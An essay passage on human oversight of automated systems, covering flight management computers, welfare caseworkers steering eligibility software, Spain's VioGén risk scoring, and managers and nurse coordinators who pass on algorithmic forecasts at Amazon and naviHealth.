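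Captains and first officers each spent nearly three times as long "head-down" in the FMS runs as in the others, partly because head-down was defined as looking at the FMS keypad and screen. Eight of the nine significant route errors across all 118 runs occurred with the FMS, because crews entered the wrong procedure or couldn't enter the right one in time. Pilots also rated the FMS runs as more work than flying by hand. One said that the system reduced the workload when it was already low, but made the job "impossible" when it was high.

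Two findings complicate the claim that input work crowds out checking. The pilot who was flying mostly kept flying while the other did the programming, so the crews protected one person's attention. A caseworker working alone can't do that. Crews also discussed the flight plan more in the FMS runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the crews may have been more aware of their route, or may just have been sorting out problems with the programming. Entering a case can teach a caseworker about it, because she sees details, such as a family's rent and wages, that she would miss if they arrived automatically.

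These crews mostly flew long routes over the Pacific and were used to operating the FMS at cruising altitude, where they had plenty of time. More practice with it near airports might have reduced the errors.

Keypads also made it harder for pilots to check each other. In an older cockpit, a pilot could see a colleague reach for a dial and turn it. With a flight management system (FMS), one pilot can change the route without any sign the other would notice, so the other has to stop what he is doing and look up the route to see the change.

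#### What pilots told the Australian investigators

The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) draws on answers from 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, about a quarter of those approached. Only 10% thought automation had gone too far, and 73% found the controls user-friendly. But 37% said there was too much programming below 10,000 feet, where crews have the least time to spare, and about half said the automation worked poorly when air traffic control made last-minute changes.

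In their examples, checks disappear as entries pile up. One pilot described a runway change while taxiing at Sydney, when the crew had to recalculate the take-off figures in a hurry, "with most cases the captain not checking the figures". In another pilot's example, the check that remained after a late change to the arrival route was a check of the input. Both pilots had to confirm the new entry against a chart while the aircraft was already supposed to be following instructions that neither had taken in.

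Several wrong entries got through before or during take-off:

- A crew entered the wrong outside air temperature, and their cross-check missed it. The automatic throttles then set too little power for take-off, and the pilots corrected it by hand while already rolling down the runway.
- A crew at Brisbane entered the wrong runway and found out only at the first turn after take-off.
- Another loaded a cost index of 1,000 instead of 100, possibly because a key had bounced, and noticed in the air that the aircraft was climbing too fast.

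Pilots caught all three errors by watching what the aircraft did, or how that differed from what they expected. The computer had accepted the entries because none was blank or in the wrong format. The Bureau's own researchers managed to enter a descent that ended below the level of the airfield. In the survey, 72% of pilots said wrong data was easy to correct, but 27% said it was hard to detect. These are pilots' reports and don't show how often such errors happen.

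In the same survey, 42% of pilots said that they sometimes had to "trick" the computer to get the result they wanted, for example by entering 240 knots so that the aircraft would hold 250. Most did it to get the right descent. These pilots were still judging the output, but correcting it meant more typing. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation regarded the habit as a significant safety concern that airlines' written procedures did not address.

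When an aircraft no longer needed to circle and wait, some air traffic controllers at Sydney first gave the pilots a simple heading to fly, because they knew that programming the next point on the route would take several keystrokes.

#### The accident near Cali

In December 1995, a Boeing 757 hit a mountain on its way to Cali, Colombia, killing nearly everyone on board. In Strauch's account, the controller had cleared the flight "to Cali", but the captain understood "direct to Cali" and reprogrammed the flight management system to fly straight to the beacon where the approach began. The system deleted the points in between, as it was designed to do. When the controller asked the crew to report passing one of those points, neither pilot could find it. They searched the system repeatedly, then turned the aircraft back towards Cali by hand and hit the mountain.

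Three years earlier, an Airbus had crashed near Kathmandu in similar circumstances. While its crew searched the system for the points they needed, the aircraft flew past the start of the approach and on towards the mountains. Strauch thinks it is possible, even likely, that both crews would have recognised their mistakes in less automated aircraft, where pilots had to work out their position from charts.

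Nobody can test that, and crews with paper charts had flown into mountains too. Both accidents also began with confusion over the radio. They show more clearly how hard it can be to stop working on an input problem. Each crew needed to ask whether the aircraft was somewhere safe, but was busy working out why the computer didn't show a particular point.

### Patriot crews and the missing middle of their training

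Workload can turn an overseer into a translator, but so can training people for the narrower job from the start. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, discusses Patriot missile crews. In both Gulf wars, Patriot shot down ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while its operators monitored it. It also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in the 2003 Iraq war, because it had misclassified what it was tracking.

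The official inquiries into those incidents named training as a contributing factor and criticised the air-defence community for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues split what a crew needs to know into three parts: facts and rules about air defence, the tactical skill of deciding what to do in a given situation, and the procedures for doing it, which soldiers call "switchology". The training they observed focused mostly on the first and third. Crews studied the system in a classroom and learned in a simulator which buttons to press, but had little practice in using their knowledge to decide what to do.

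Bainbridge had noticed the same contradiction in industry, where companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their judgment. Even with plenty of time, a Patriot crew trained this way might not have known what a misclassified aircraft looked like.

The report is an overview and doesn't measure crews' performance, so it can't show how many of the mistaken firings better training would have prevented. It recommends realistic scenarios, a proper review after each exercise, and enough time for crews to become experts. It also recommends that designers make the tasks left to people a coherent job, since an operator who can't see how his tasks fit together will struggle to understand what the system is doing.

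### What has changed since

Since the surveys of the 1980s and 1990s, some changes in aviation have moved or removed input work. Newer FMS software has pages for an alternative route, so pilots can enter a second possible runway during a quiet period instead of at 3,000 feet. Datalink lets an airline send the flight plan straight to the FMS before departure, which De Winter notes spares the crew a time-consuming task. Lee and colleagues had also suggested datalink for approaches, but warned that designers should find out whether it would keep pilots' heads down even longer.

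Other changes made errors easier to notice. The United States completed new certification standards for flight guidance systems in 2006, partly in response to pilots' confusion about modes. Aircraft also gained systems that warn the crew when their predicted path leads towards high ground. Strauch credits these and better displays with much of the decline in crashes like those at Cali and Kathmandu. A terrain warning gives pilots an independent check because it compares the aircraft's path with the ground beneath it, whatever route anyone has entered. Pilots don't have to enter anything to get the warning.

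Training has improved less evenly. The US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2013 that "in many cases the pilots train themselves" to use the automation, on ordinary flights without supervision. Strauch blames cost, since training brings in no revenue and airlines have little financial reason to exceed what regulators require. Airliners have nevertheless become much safer. The United States had two or three major airline accidents in a typical year when Bainbridge's paper appeared, and far fewer by the time Strauch wrote in 2017. More reliable equipment, better procedures and closer oversight all contributed, so automation doesn't explain the whole improvement, but these figures make it hard to argue that it has simply made flying worse.

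Automation can reduce both input work and errors. In the NASA simulator, crews reported the least work when they used the ordinary autopilot without the FMS, less than when they flew by hand. At most one of the nine significant route errors happened in those autopilot runs. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots dealing with an emergency on board planned further ahead when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think.

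The benefits office could try something similar by getting wage and rent figures directly from employers and landlords. Suppose this cut the time to fill in the form from seven minutes to two. With sixty cases, the caseworker would have six minutes to check each one, twice what she needs. But if the office doubled her caseload to 120 in response, input would take 240 minutes, and the remaining 240 would be enough for only 80 checks. Forty cases a day would go unchecked, as many as with the seven-minute form.

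## Discretion hidden in the inputs: welfare offices and police risk forms

A caseworker who spends her whole day filling in the form may still decide who gets welfare payments, if she can choose between honest entries that lead to different results. She then keeps some *discretion*, the freedom to choose between outcomes the rules allow, in a job that appears to have none.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how officials' discretion changed as computers took over more of the work in large Dutch agencies. Their account covers agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed laws, and they left open whether it also applies to teaching, nursing or policing.

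### From the street to the screen to the system

Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucracy* for public services whose staff deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion over what those people receive. The Dutch office for student grants once worked this way. Its officials judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, which could mean estimating the income of a shopkeeper who kept no proper accounts. Some phoned students to ask how they were doing. They could decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

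The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A program that prints standard letters needs a fixed set of possible decisions, and once those exist, the office knows which facts it has to collect. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*. After a new law in 1986, staff only typed in the students' forms. The computer decided each case and printed a letter, and no official considered the case unless the student objected.

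In the 1990s, students began sending in their details electronically and the office began using data held by other agencies, so it needed fewer and fewer typists. In the resulting *system-level bureaucracy*, computers handle routine cases from beginning to end, and most of the remaining staff design and maintain the systems, answer questions or deal with objections.

Dutch traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and if the driver refused to pay a fine, a prosecutor and then a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, cameras photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a central agency's computer sent the fine. The new law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce the fine for a driver who showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing.

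Bovens and Zouridis argue that the system designers inherited the officials' discretion. When a programmer decides what a vague legal term means, that decision applies to every applicant. For example, designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation. The designers are also translators, from law into code, but they choose the terms that the typists and students then have to use.

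The two scholars returned to the subject with a colleague almost twenty years later in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). They report that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The software also selects which cases go to an official, such as those that match a rule for possible fraud. The discretion of software developers had grown, and data analysts had joined them, searching for patterns that suggest, for instance, which tax returns deserve a closer look. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve what the developers and analysts propose.

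The later account also pays more attention to the discretion that officials at the screen level kept. They had some choice in how they interpreted and entered information, and in complicated areas of law they can still "manipulate the way they feed the system". The account cites Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded in 2007 that computers had hidden officials' discretion instead of moving it elsewhere.

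| Stage | What an official does in an ordinary case | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street level | Meets the applicant, weighs the facts and decides | The official, though a superior may have to sign |
| Screen level | Enters the facts, and at most accepts or rejects the result | Mainly the people who write the rules and software, but also the official, through her entries |
| System level | Nothing | Designers and data analysts, with officials handling exceptions and objections |

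### Choosing from a menu in Ontario

The clearest evidence of discretion at the screen level comes from Ontario Works, a welfare programme in Canada. Its caseworkers select facts about a client from drop-down menus in the Social Assistance Management System (SAMS), which uses these entries to determine whether the client is eligible. In *Displacement as Regulation*, Raso (2017) studied how the caseworkers made decisions and how they and the software changed each other's role.

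Software of this kind can reduce caseworkers to data entry clerks, but Raso found that they learned which entries produced which results. They used this knowledge to "expertly translate and input client data" so that the program's decisions came closer to their own view of what clients needed and what the law said.

An invented case shows how a single entry can do this. A woman rents a room in a friend's flat. She earns $300 a month and he earns $2,400, and he sometimes buys the food. To receive the benefit, she must have an income below $800.

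1. The woman describes how she lives. The caseworker concludes that the two aren't a couple, that he doesn't support her, and that she should get the benefit.
2. The menu for living arrangements includes "shares a household" and "rents a room". The woman does both, since she pays rent but uses the same kitchen.
3. The caseworker remembers from earlier cases that "shares a household" makes the program add up the incomes of all the adults. The total would be $2,700, and the program would refuse the claim.
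4. She selects "rents a room". The program counts only the woman's $300 and grants the benefit.
5. The file now contains the entry, the income and the decision. It doesn't show that the caseworker had made up her mind before the program ran, or that another entry would have reversed the result.

This still follows the input translator's path in the earlier diagram, J → X → M → D, but the caseworker knows enough about the program to work backwards from the result she wants to an entry that will produce it. If the software lets her change an entry after seeing the result, she doesn't need that knowledge, because she can try each possible entry.

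Her power has limits. If the friend were the woman's husband, the caseworker could only get the same result by lying.

Raso's study is qualitative, so it can explain how caseworkers steer the program but not how often. A decision that matches a caseworker's view of the law may also still be wrong.

### Who can see the choice

Among caseworkers, these methods were common knowledge. Programme managers, auditors and the people receiving benefits couldn't see them, according to Raso.

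The invented case suggests why. The manager sees a claim that the program approved. An auditor who checks the entry against the rules finds "rents a room" reasonable, and one who recalculates the benefit gets the program's result. The woman gets a letter. None of them has any reason to ask whether the caseworker could have entered something else.

This is a good outcome for the woman. Unlike many official reviewers, the caseworker knew the woman's circumstances and had the power to act on them. She also had a view of what the result should be and made sure the program produced it, so she was more than a typist, even though the software records only her typing.

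Suppose the woman had gone to the next desk, where another caseworker thinks that a man who buys the food is supporting her. He selects "shares a household" and the program refuses her claim. His file looks as correct as his colleague's would have. The woman can object to the refusal, but she won't know to dispute his choice unless someone explains how the program treats the two entries. In the old Dutch grants office, a superior at least had to sign the decision, and might have asked why a girl was getting less money than a boy.

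The workaround also hides faults in the program. If the law never meant a flatmate's income to count, someone ought to correct the rule in the software. But every time a caseworker gets round it, one fewer claimant complains, and the managers have less reason to think that anything is wrong. Newly hired caseworkers who haven't learned the trick continue to refuse people. And if an analyst later uses the files to improve the program, she will be learning from entries that caseworkers chose for their effects. (Such entries may leave statistical traces that she could look for.)

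Some faults become public despite workarounds. Raso cites a December 2014 *Toronto Star* article headlined "Scrap welfare software until glitches fixed, union urges". But it is easier to complain publicly about a program that breaks down than about one that produces the right payment as long as staff know what to select. Reporting the second kind of fault would also mean admitting to the workaround.

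The airline pilots who typed 240 knots to make their aircraft hold 250 were in a similar position, but both could read the actual speed from the instruments. A welfare office has no comparable way to check whether a woman and her flatmate are a couple.

### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a form about her, the man and what happened. VioGén, a program the interior ministry launched in 2007, uses the answers to score the risk that he will attack her again. The risk level determines which protective measures the police must take.

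Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) explains the calculation. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, worked with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence. The form introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, and the program adds up the weights of those that the officer marks as present:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if indicator *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is its weight. In an earlier version, a total above 21.886 moved a case from low to medium risk, and a mental disorder in the aggressor counted for 3 points. If a case had 20 points from other indicators, an officer who marked that one raised the total to 23 and the risk level from low to medium.

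Some indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, are fairly factual, while others, such as "signs of extreme jealousy", require interpretation. One indicator is the woman's own belief that he might seriously hurt or kill her, so her judgement counts in the score only as one item among many, and only if the officer records it.

The designers chose the thresholds to keep most dangerous cases out of the lowest category and put most of the grave ones above medium, but they also wanted the number of cases at each level to suit the resources available for protection. So a "low" score reflects how much protection the police can provide as well as how dangerous the man is.

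#### What the 95% figure means

VioGén explicitly allows officers to raise the risk score if they think the program has underestimated the risk, but not to lower it. Eticas reports that officers keep the program's score in 95% of cases and concludes that they are handing their judgement over to the system.

The figure comes from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, so it is older than the 2019 form and much older than the present rules. It may still be roughly right, but it doesn't establish how officers use the system today.

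Even in 2014, the 95% rate of unchanged scores couldn't show how many officers had stopped thinking. Officers who can only raise a score have to leave it alone when they think it is too high. Those cases count towards the 95%, as do cases where the officer agreed with the score or never considered it. A more useful measure would be the share of too-low scores that officers raised. If 6% of scores were too low and officers correctly raised 5% of all scores, they would have caught five out of every six that were too low, and the rate of unchanged scores would still be 95%.

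Eticas also cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on the automated scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. That is better evidence of a problem, since the pandemic presumably didn't make the program more accurate.

Any missed case can be very serious. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and VioGén classified about 85% of the women as facing little risk of another attack. Officers may have the most reason to question these low scores, but there are a great many of them.

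#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A new protocol and a new version of the software, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025. Instruction 1/2025 from the interior ministry's security department sets out the rules (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). The protocol states that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not he agrees with the program. The detailed rules are narrower and let him raise the risk level when he has seen signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. The program uses no machine learning, and its thresholds don't change as it runs.

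The protocol abolished the lowest level, "not appreciated", which meant that the program had found no particular risk. According to Eticas, 45% of active cases were at that level in 2021. The ministry acknowledged that the name did not seem to match what happened afterwards, because some of these women suffered further attacks, which could be serious. The lowest level is now "low". The new label is more accurate, but changing the label does not itself protect a woman, and officers may wait up to 90 days before reassessing a low-risk case if no court measures are in force.

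The inputs are also easier to challenge now that officers must tell the woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* found that only 35% of the women in its small sample knew their score. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a *New York Times* investigation, likewise reports that the victims interviewed rarely knew what part the algorithm had played. A woman who hears that her case is low risk, and why, can point out that the man owns a knife and has threatened her with it. The court also receives the officer's answer to every indicator, a fuller record than an Ontario auditor could get of the entries a caseworker rejected.

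But the ban on lowering the score doesn't cover the answers that produce it. An officer who doubts the woman can still mark an indicator as absent, or as "not known". To limit this, the protocol instructs officers to compare information from the victim, the aggressor, witnesses and documents, and to leave as few answers as possible unknown. It also lets them fill in the form as many times as necessary, for up to 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. This gives them time to add information, but an officer could also see a score and then adjust his answers, though that doesn't mean officers do so.

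Officers also have some explicit discretion to end police monitoring. They can make a low-risk case inactive if no criminal court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are clearly absent. They must first contact the woman, reassess the risk, and record both steps.

In January 2026, the region of Extremadura agreed to bring its own units into VioGén, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026). The agreement covers who takes part in the system and did not change the rule on raising scores.

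Researchers outside the government have had trouble checking how well VioGén works. The ministry refused Eticas access to its databases, and Eticas published its audit anyway. In a newspaper report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, ministry sources dismissed the audit for relying on "only 31 interviews" when there had been more than five million risk assessments. The objection is fair, but the ministry could have answered it by providing the data. VioGén also has independent defenders, including the criminologist Juanjo Medina, who has compared tools of this kind and considers it "among the best things available", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

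### Does limiting discretion protect people?

The story of the girl who could sew is a good argument for computers. She received less money because she could sew, which had nothing to do with her studies, and a different official might have treated her differently. A program with no field for sewing can't produce that result. Zouridis and colleagues worry about the power of software developers, but they accept that automation has made large agencies fairer and more efficient in many respects, and that individual officials' prejudices no longer affect who gets benefits.

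Some evidence suggests that decisions also become more accurate. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of a decision, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level office may therefore be only the third-best option. Such an office uses much less of the official's judgement, but its program still can't do the whole job.

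A program can also be arbitrary when it applies a rule to someone the rule plainly doesn't suit. A driver gets the same fine whether or not the traffic sign was missing. Mistakes in the data can also be hard to correct. Zouridis and colleagues describe Dutch systems in which staff could not delete a wrong code and could only attach a note saying it was wrong, while other agencies went on using the same data. Collins (2016) studied case managers in Ontario who worked under complex and sometimes contradictory policy directives, and argued that following policy without exception could conflict with giving people access to the services the policy was meant to provide.

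Dutch child benefit changes when a child turns six or twelve, so an official needs only the date of birth to apply that rule. But someone has to interpret the facts to decide whether two adults are a couple or whether a man's jealousy is extreme. When the law depends on questions like these, a drop-down menu moves the discretion to a point before the decision rather than removing it, and a claimant is less likely to find out about it there. The second Ontario caseworker could treat the woman as unfairly as the old grants office treated the girl, and he could point to the program's decision to justify it.

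Spain restricts officers' discretion to lower a risk score but not to raise it, which makes sense when underestimating a risk could lead to a woman's death. An officer who thinks she is exaggerating can't simply lower her score. But an officer with good evidence of a false alarm can't correct it either, and the police may spend hours on that case that another woman needed.

Welfare offices could make their discretion just as visible. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the algorithm doesn't cover. Under such a clause, the first caseworker could enter "shares a household", let the program refuse the claim, and then pay the woman anyway, noting that her flatmate doesn't support her. This would take longer than choosing the other entry, and the caseworker's manager might disagree with the decision. But the manager would know that the caseworker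 had made an exception, and if similar notes accumulated, someone might change the rule.

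## Managers who pass on an algorithm's decisions

While the programs in welfare offices and police stations score members of the public, others score employees, and the operators of these programs are usually managers. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software for parts of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting the pace, rating workers and disciplining them. Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 to describe how companies like Uber and Lyft direct drivers without formally employing them (Wood, *Algorithmic Management*, 2024). The EU now regulates such companies through its Platform Work Directive, but similar software has spread to warehouses, shops and factories.

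Some platform companies have almost no middle managers. *The Ghost of Middle Management* describes how these companies replace them imperfectly with software and leave workers to do the remaining tasks without pay. Conventional employers mostly keep their managers. Wood distinguishes three levels of algorithmic management by what those managers can do. At the "conditional" level, a manager is expected to step in when the system prompts her. At the "high" level, the system can run without her, and at the "full" level, she can't intervene. Most of the systems researchers have studied are conditional.

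An employer with a conditional system can truthfully say that a manager is involved, and may name her as the human check, but the system decides when to involve her. It might prompt her to speak to a worker whose rate has fallen below the target. If the target is too high for everyone, it would send her many of these prompts but none to review the target.

Managers also depend on the software for some of what they used to know first-hand. A shift manager who once found out who was struggling by walking around now checks a dashboard. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied how a German logistics company introduced algorithmic management. Knowledge became centralised and workers lost power, even though the company's managers weren't trying to build a surveillance system.

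### What Amazon's managers in Poland still decided

*The Algorithm's Middlemen* studies managers in this position through interviews with 26 middle managers at Amazon warehouses in Poland, 14 in 2018–19 and 12 in 2023–25. They ranged from new area managers to operations managers in charge of whole shifts or departments.

Amazon's central systems forecast how much work each warehouse will have, and managers are supposed to staff it accordingly. Almost all the managers interviewed had private doubts about the forecasts. One said that three or four systems gave conflicting predictions of deliveries and unloading, so he "might as well pull out a crystal ball". Another put the error rate at 40 or 50%.

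Managers often had better information. When it rained for weeks in Germany one summer, they knew Germans would stay in and order things. They called the temporary work agencies and prepared overtime, and the orders came. One manager wondered why a whole team in Seattle, with customer data from around the world, couldn't make the same connection.

For staffing, these managers were overseers. They judged the forecast against an independent standard, the weather, and could change the outcome by granting leave or arranging overtime. Some kept their own spreadsheets for things the official systems left out.

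The managers had less power over the productivity rates. They couldn't change how the software calculated a rate, but they had some choice in how they used it. One manager avoided quoting figures to workers and would ask instead, "Tell me, Robert, why is your productivity 20% lower" than that of others on the line? The question still contains a figure, but it gives Robert a chance to mention that something broke down. Another would set aside a bad report if a worker's computer had failed. A third gave older workers jobs that didn't require reading the small print on a scanner. In staff evaluations, managers quoted Amazon's official "Leadership Principles" to defend people with poor numbers.

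Some such judgement is unavoidable. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon warehouse workers for two years and interviewed 16 of them. They found discrepancies between the work the tracking system recorded and the work people had done, and someone had to resolve them. A manager who listens to the worker's explanation collects information that the scanner missed.

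At other times the same managers only passed things on. Each shift began with a "stand-up", a meeting of about five minutes at which they praised the last results and announced the next targets from a script. One manager described wondering who the meeting was for, since the workers were just waiting for it to end.

#### What they hid

The manager who estimated the error rate at 40 or 50% didn't try to persuade anyone that the forecasts were wrong. His team adjusted its staffing without telling senior managers, and afterwards explained any difference from the plan with "a good, cohesive narrative". Another manager said the aim was for everything to show green on the performance boards, even though some of the measures contradicted each other.

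The managers had reasons to keep quiet. One asked two or three questions at the end of a meeting and was reprimanded the next day for making the warehouse look bad. Another stood up for employees against the rules, lost the support of the human resources department, and believed someone had then set a trap for him. A third was the only person left from a team of about ten. Objecting openly could damage a manager's career, while quietly correcting a decision kept the parcels moving and required only extra work. But that work added up, and one manager doubted that anyone could keep giving workers individual attention in the long run.

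The researchers found their interviewees through acquaintances, which may have brought in more frustrated managers than usual. They looked for interviews that didn't fit the pattern and compared what people told them with internal documents and dashboards. Still, the 40 or 50% is one manager's estimate, and managers may like to think they protect their staff. Asking the staff would help. *Lost in Automation* (2025) draws on 51 interviews with both managers and shop-floor workers at three Spanish "dark stores", which are laid out like shops but only prepare online orders. Interviewing both groups lets researchers compare a manager's account of softening the system with the experience of someone like Robert.

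### Is this work a check or a cover?

Welcman and Zalmanson (2025), in *The Shock Absorbers of Algorithmic Management*, found similar behaviour at an on-demand public transport service that employs its drivers. The software conflicted with the drivers' working lives in how it allocated and paced the work, the information it gave people, how it organised the work, and how it assessed performance. Managers and operators shielded drivers from some of the pressure, interpreted unclear instructions, built a professional community, and put the ratings in context. Welcman and Zalmanson call this mediation "a necessary infrastructure" for governing algorithms well.

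*The Algorithm's Middlemen* is much more pessimistic about the same kind of work. It argues that when managers correct bad forecasts, senior management sees a system that works well and has no reason to think it is fragile. Managers who soften the results may also make the system look fair enough to discourage resistance.

A correction can do both. Suppose the system forecasts 10,000 parcels and a warehouse schedules staff for that many, but 15,000 arrive. A manager who has noticed the rain brings in enough extra staff to handle the other 5,000.

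Late parcels = parcels that arrive − (parcels planned for + extra parcels the manager's staff can handle)

This gives 15,000 − (10,000 + 5,000) = 0. The manager has prevented 5,000 late parcels, so her correction was a check on that day's plan. Headquarters could still discover that the forecast was wrong by comparing it with the number of parcels that arrived. It would be harder to discover how many parcels would have been late without her. If headquarters looks only at late parcels, a forecast that is wrong by half looks as good as a perfect one, and nobody has much reason to pay for a better one.

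She could stop correcting the forecasts so that headquarters would notice the errors, but the workers would suffer first, through a frantic shift or a day without work. The same goes for the manager who keeps an older man away from a scanner he can't read. It seems unfair to blame either of them for the system's survival.

The two studies make fairly similar practical recommendations. Welcman and Zalmanson recommend that organisations invest in the people who mediate as well as in the algorithms. *The Algorithm's Middlemen* recommends that employers officially recognise this work and that unions represent middle managers too. It also acknowledges that enough shared workarounds can change a system, for example when a company rewrites a target that its managers have long treated as unrealistic.

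The disagreement is therefore largely about whether corrections reach anyone who can change the software. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, the Polish managers intervened but Amazon often didn't learn, much as Ontario's caseworkers got round a bad rule without getting it fixed. Whether corrections get through may depend more on the workplace than on the software. One Polish manager reported that his French and British colleagues could say on European calls that something was impossible, but he could not. Wood reports that works councils, which represent a company's employees, gave workers significant influence over algorithmic management in some German cases, though councils without strong unions behind them could be powerless. He also warns that this field tends to generalise from single cases, and each of these studies covers one company or a few sites.

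### Care coordinators and a predicted length of stay

Amazon's Polish managers could ignore a forecast and still meet their targets, because the company judged them mainly on the warehouse's performance. But former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US insurer UnitedHealth Group, have described a target they could meet only by matching the prediction.

naviHealth manages care after hospital treatment for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65. Its program, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of about six million earlier patients. It then estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, follow the patient's progress and plan for the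 return home.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the program for the health news site STAT, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*. One patient, Dolores Millam, entered a nursing home in August 2020 after surgery on a broken leg. Her doctor had told her to keep her weight off the leg for at least six weeks, but the program predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted stay ended, UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying. An outside reviewer agreed with the insurer. Millam's stay lasted nearly three months and cost almost $40,000. A judge later ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

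STAT also obtained internal documents about how naviHealth measured its staff. Potter's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* (2023) quotes the passage on the 2023 target, which was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the program projected. Former employees told STAT that staff could be disciplined or fired for missing it, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The Online Journalism Awards' summary of the investigation, *Denied by AI*, calls the 1% an "overall target", which suggests that the company averaged it over many patients.

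Even as an average, 1% is a small margin. Suppose a coordinator has twenty patients and the program predicts 15 days for each, or 300 days in total. To meet the target, she can exceed that by only three days. One patient who stays as long as Millam did adds about 70 days. To make up for it, the other nineteen would have to leave about three and a half days earlier than predicted, on average.

#### The company's reply

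UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News, in *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the program's predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". The fullest account is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, filed in court in February 2026. It says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who can approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company maintains that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

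One of STAT's cases raises doubts about this. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the program's estimate of 16.6 days when saying that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day. However, her insurer wasn't UnitedHealth, which didn't buy naviHealth until 2020.

Even if the doctors never look at the prediction, it can affect which patients they see and when. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, but says that they make the final choice of date. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the patient to a doctor, who may end the payments. Approving more days is the only coverage decision coordinators can make alone, and under the reported target, it can count against them once a patient has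 passed the predicted date.

#### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

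UnitedHealth Group argued that the coordinators' targets and other performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*. The court called documents about them "directly relevant" and ordered the company to give the patients' lawyers records of the coordinators' performance, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The order does not decide whether the company broke its promise.

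The case was still some way from trial in the autumn. On 1 September, a magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the patients' lawyers until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). As of August, the patients had not yet asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

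The complaint against UnitedHealth bases the widely quoted "90% error rate" for the program on the share of denials overturned on appeal, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't show how often the other denials were wrong. Another widely quoted figure comes from a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the prediction alone.

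### Why a target for agreement punishes good overrides

Whatever the court decides about UnitedHealth, the reported target shows how an employer can turn overseers into translators without removing any of their formal powers. The table below lists the four possible results when a coordinator follows or overrides a prediction that a patient will be ready to leave on day 15.

| | The patient is ready on day 15 | The patient needs another week |
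|---|---|---|
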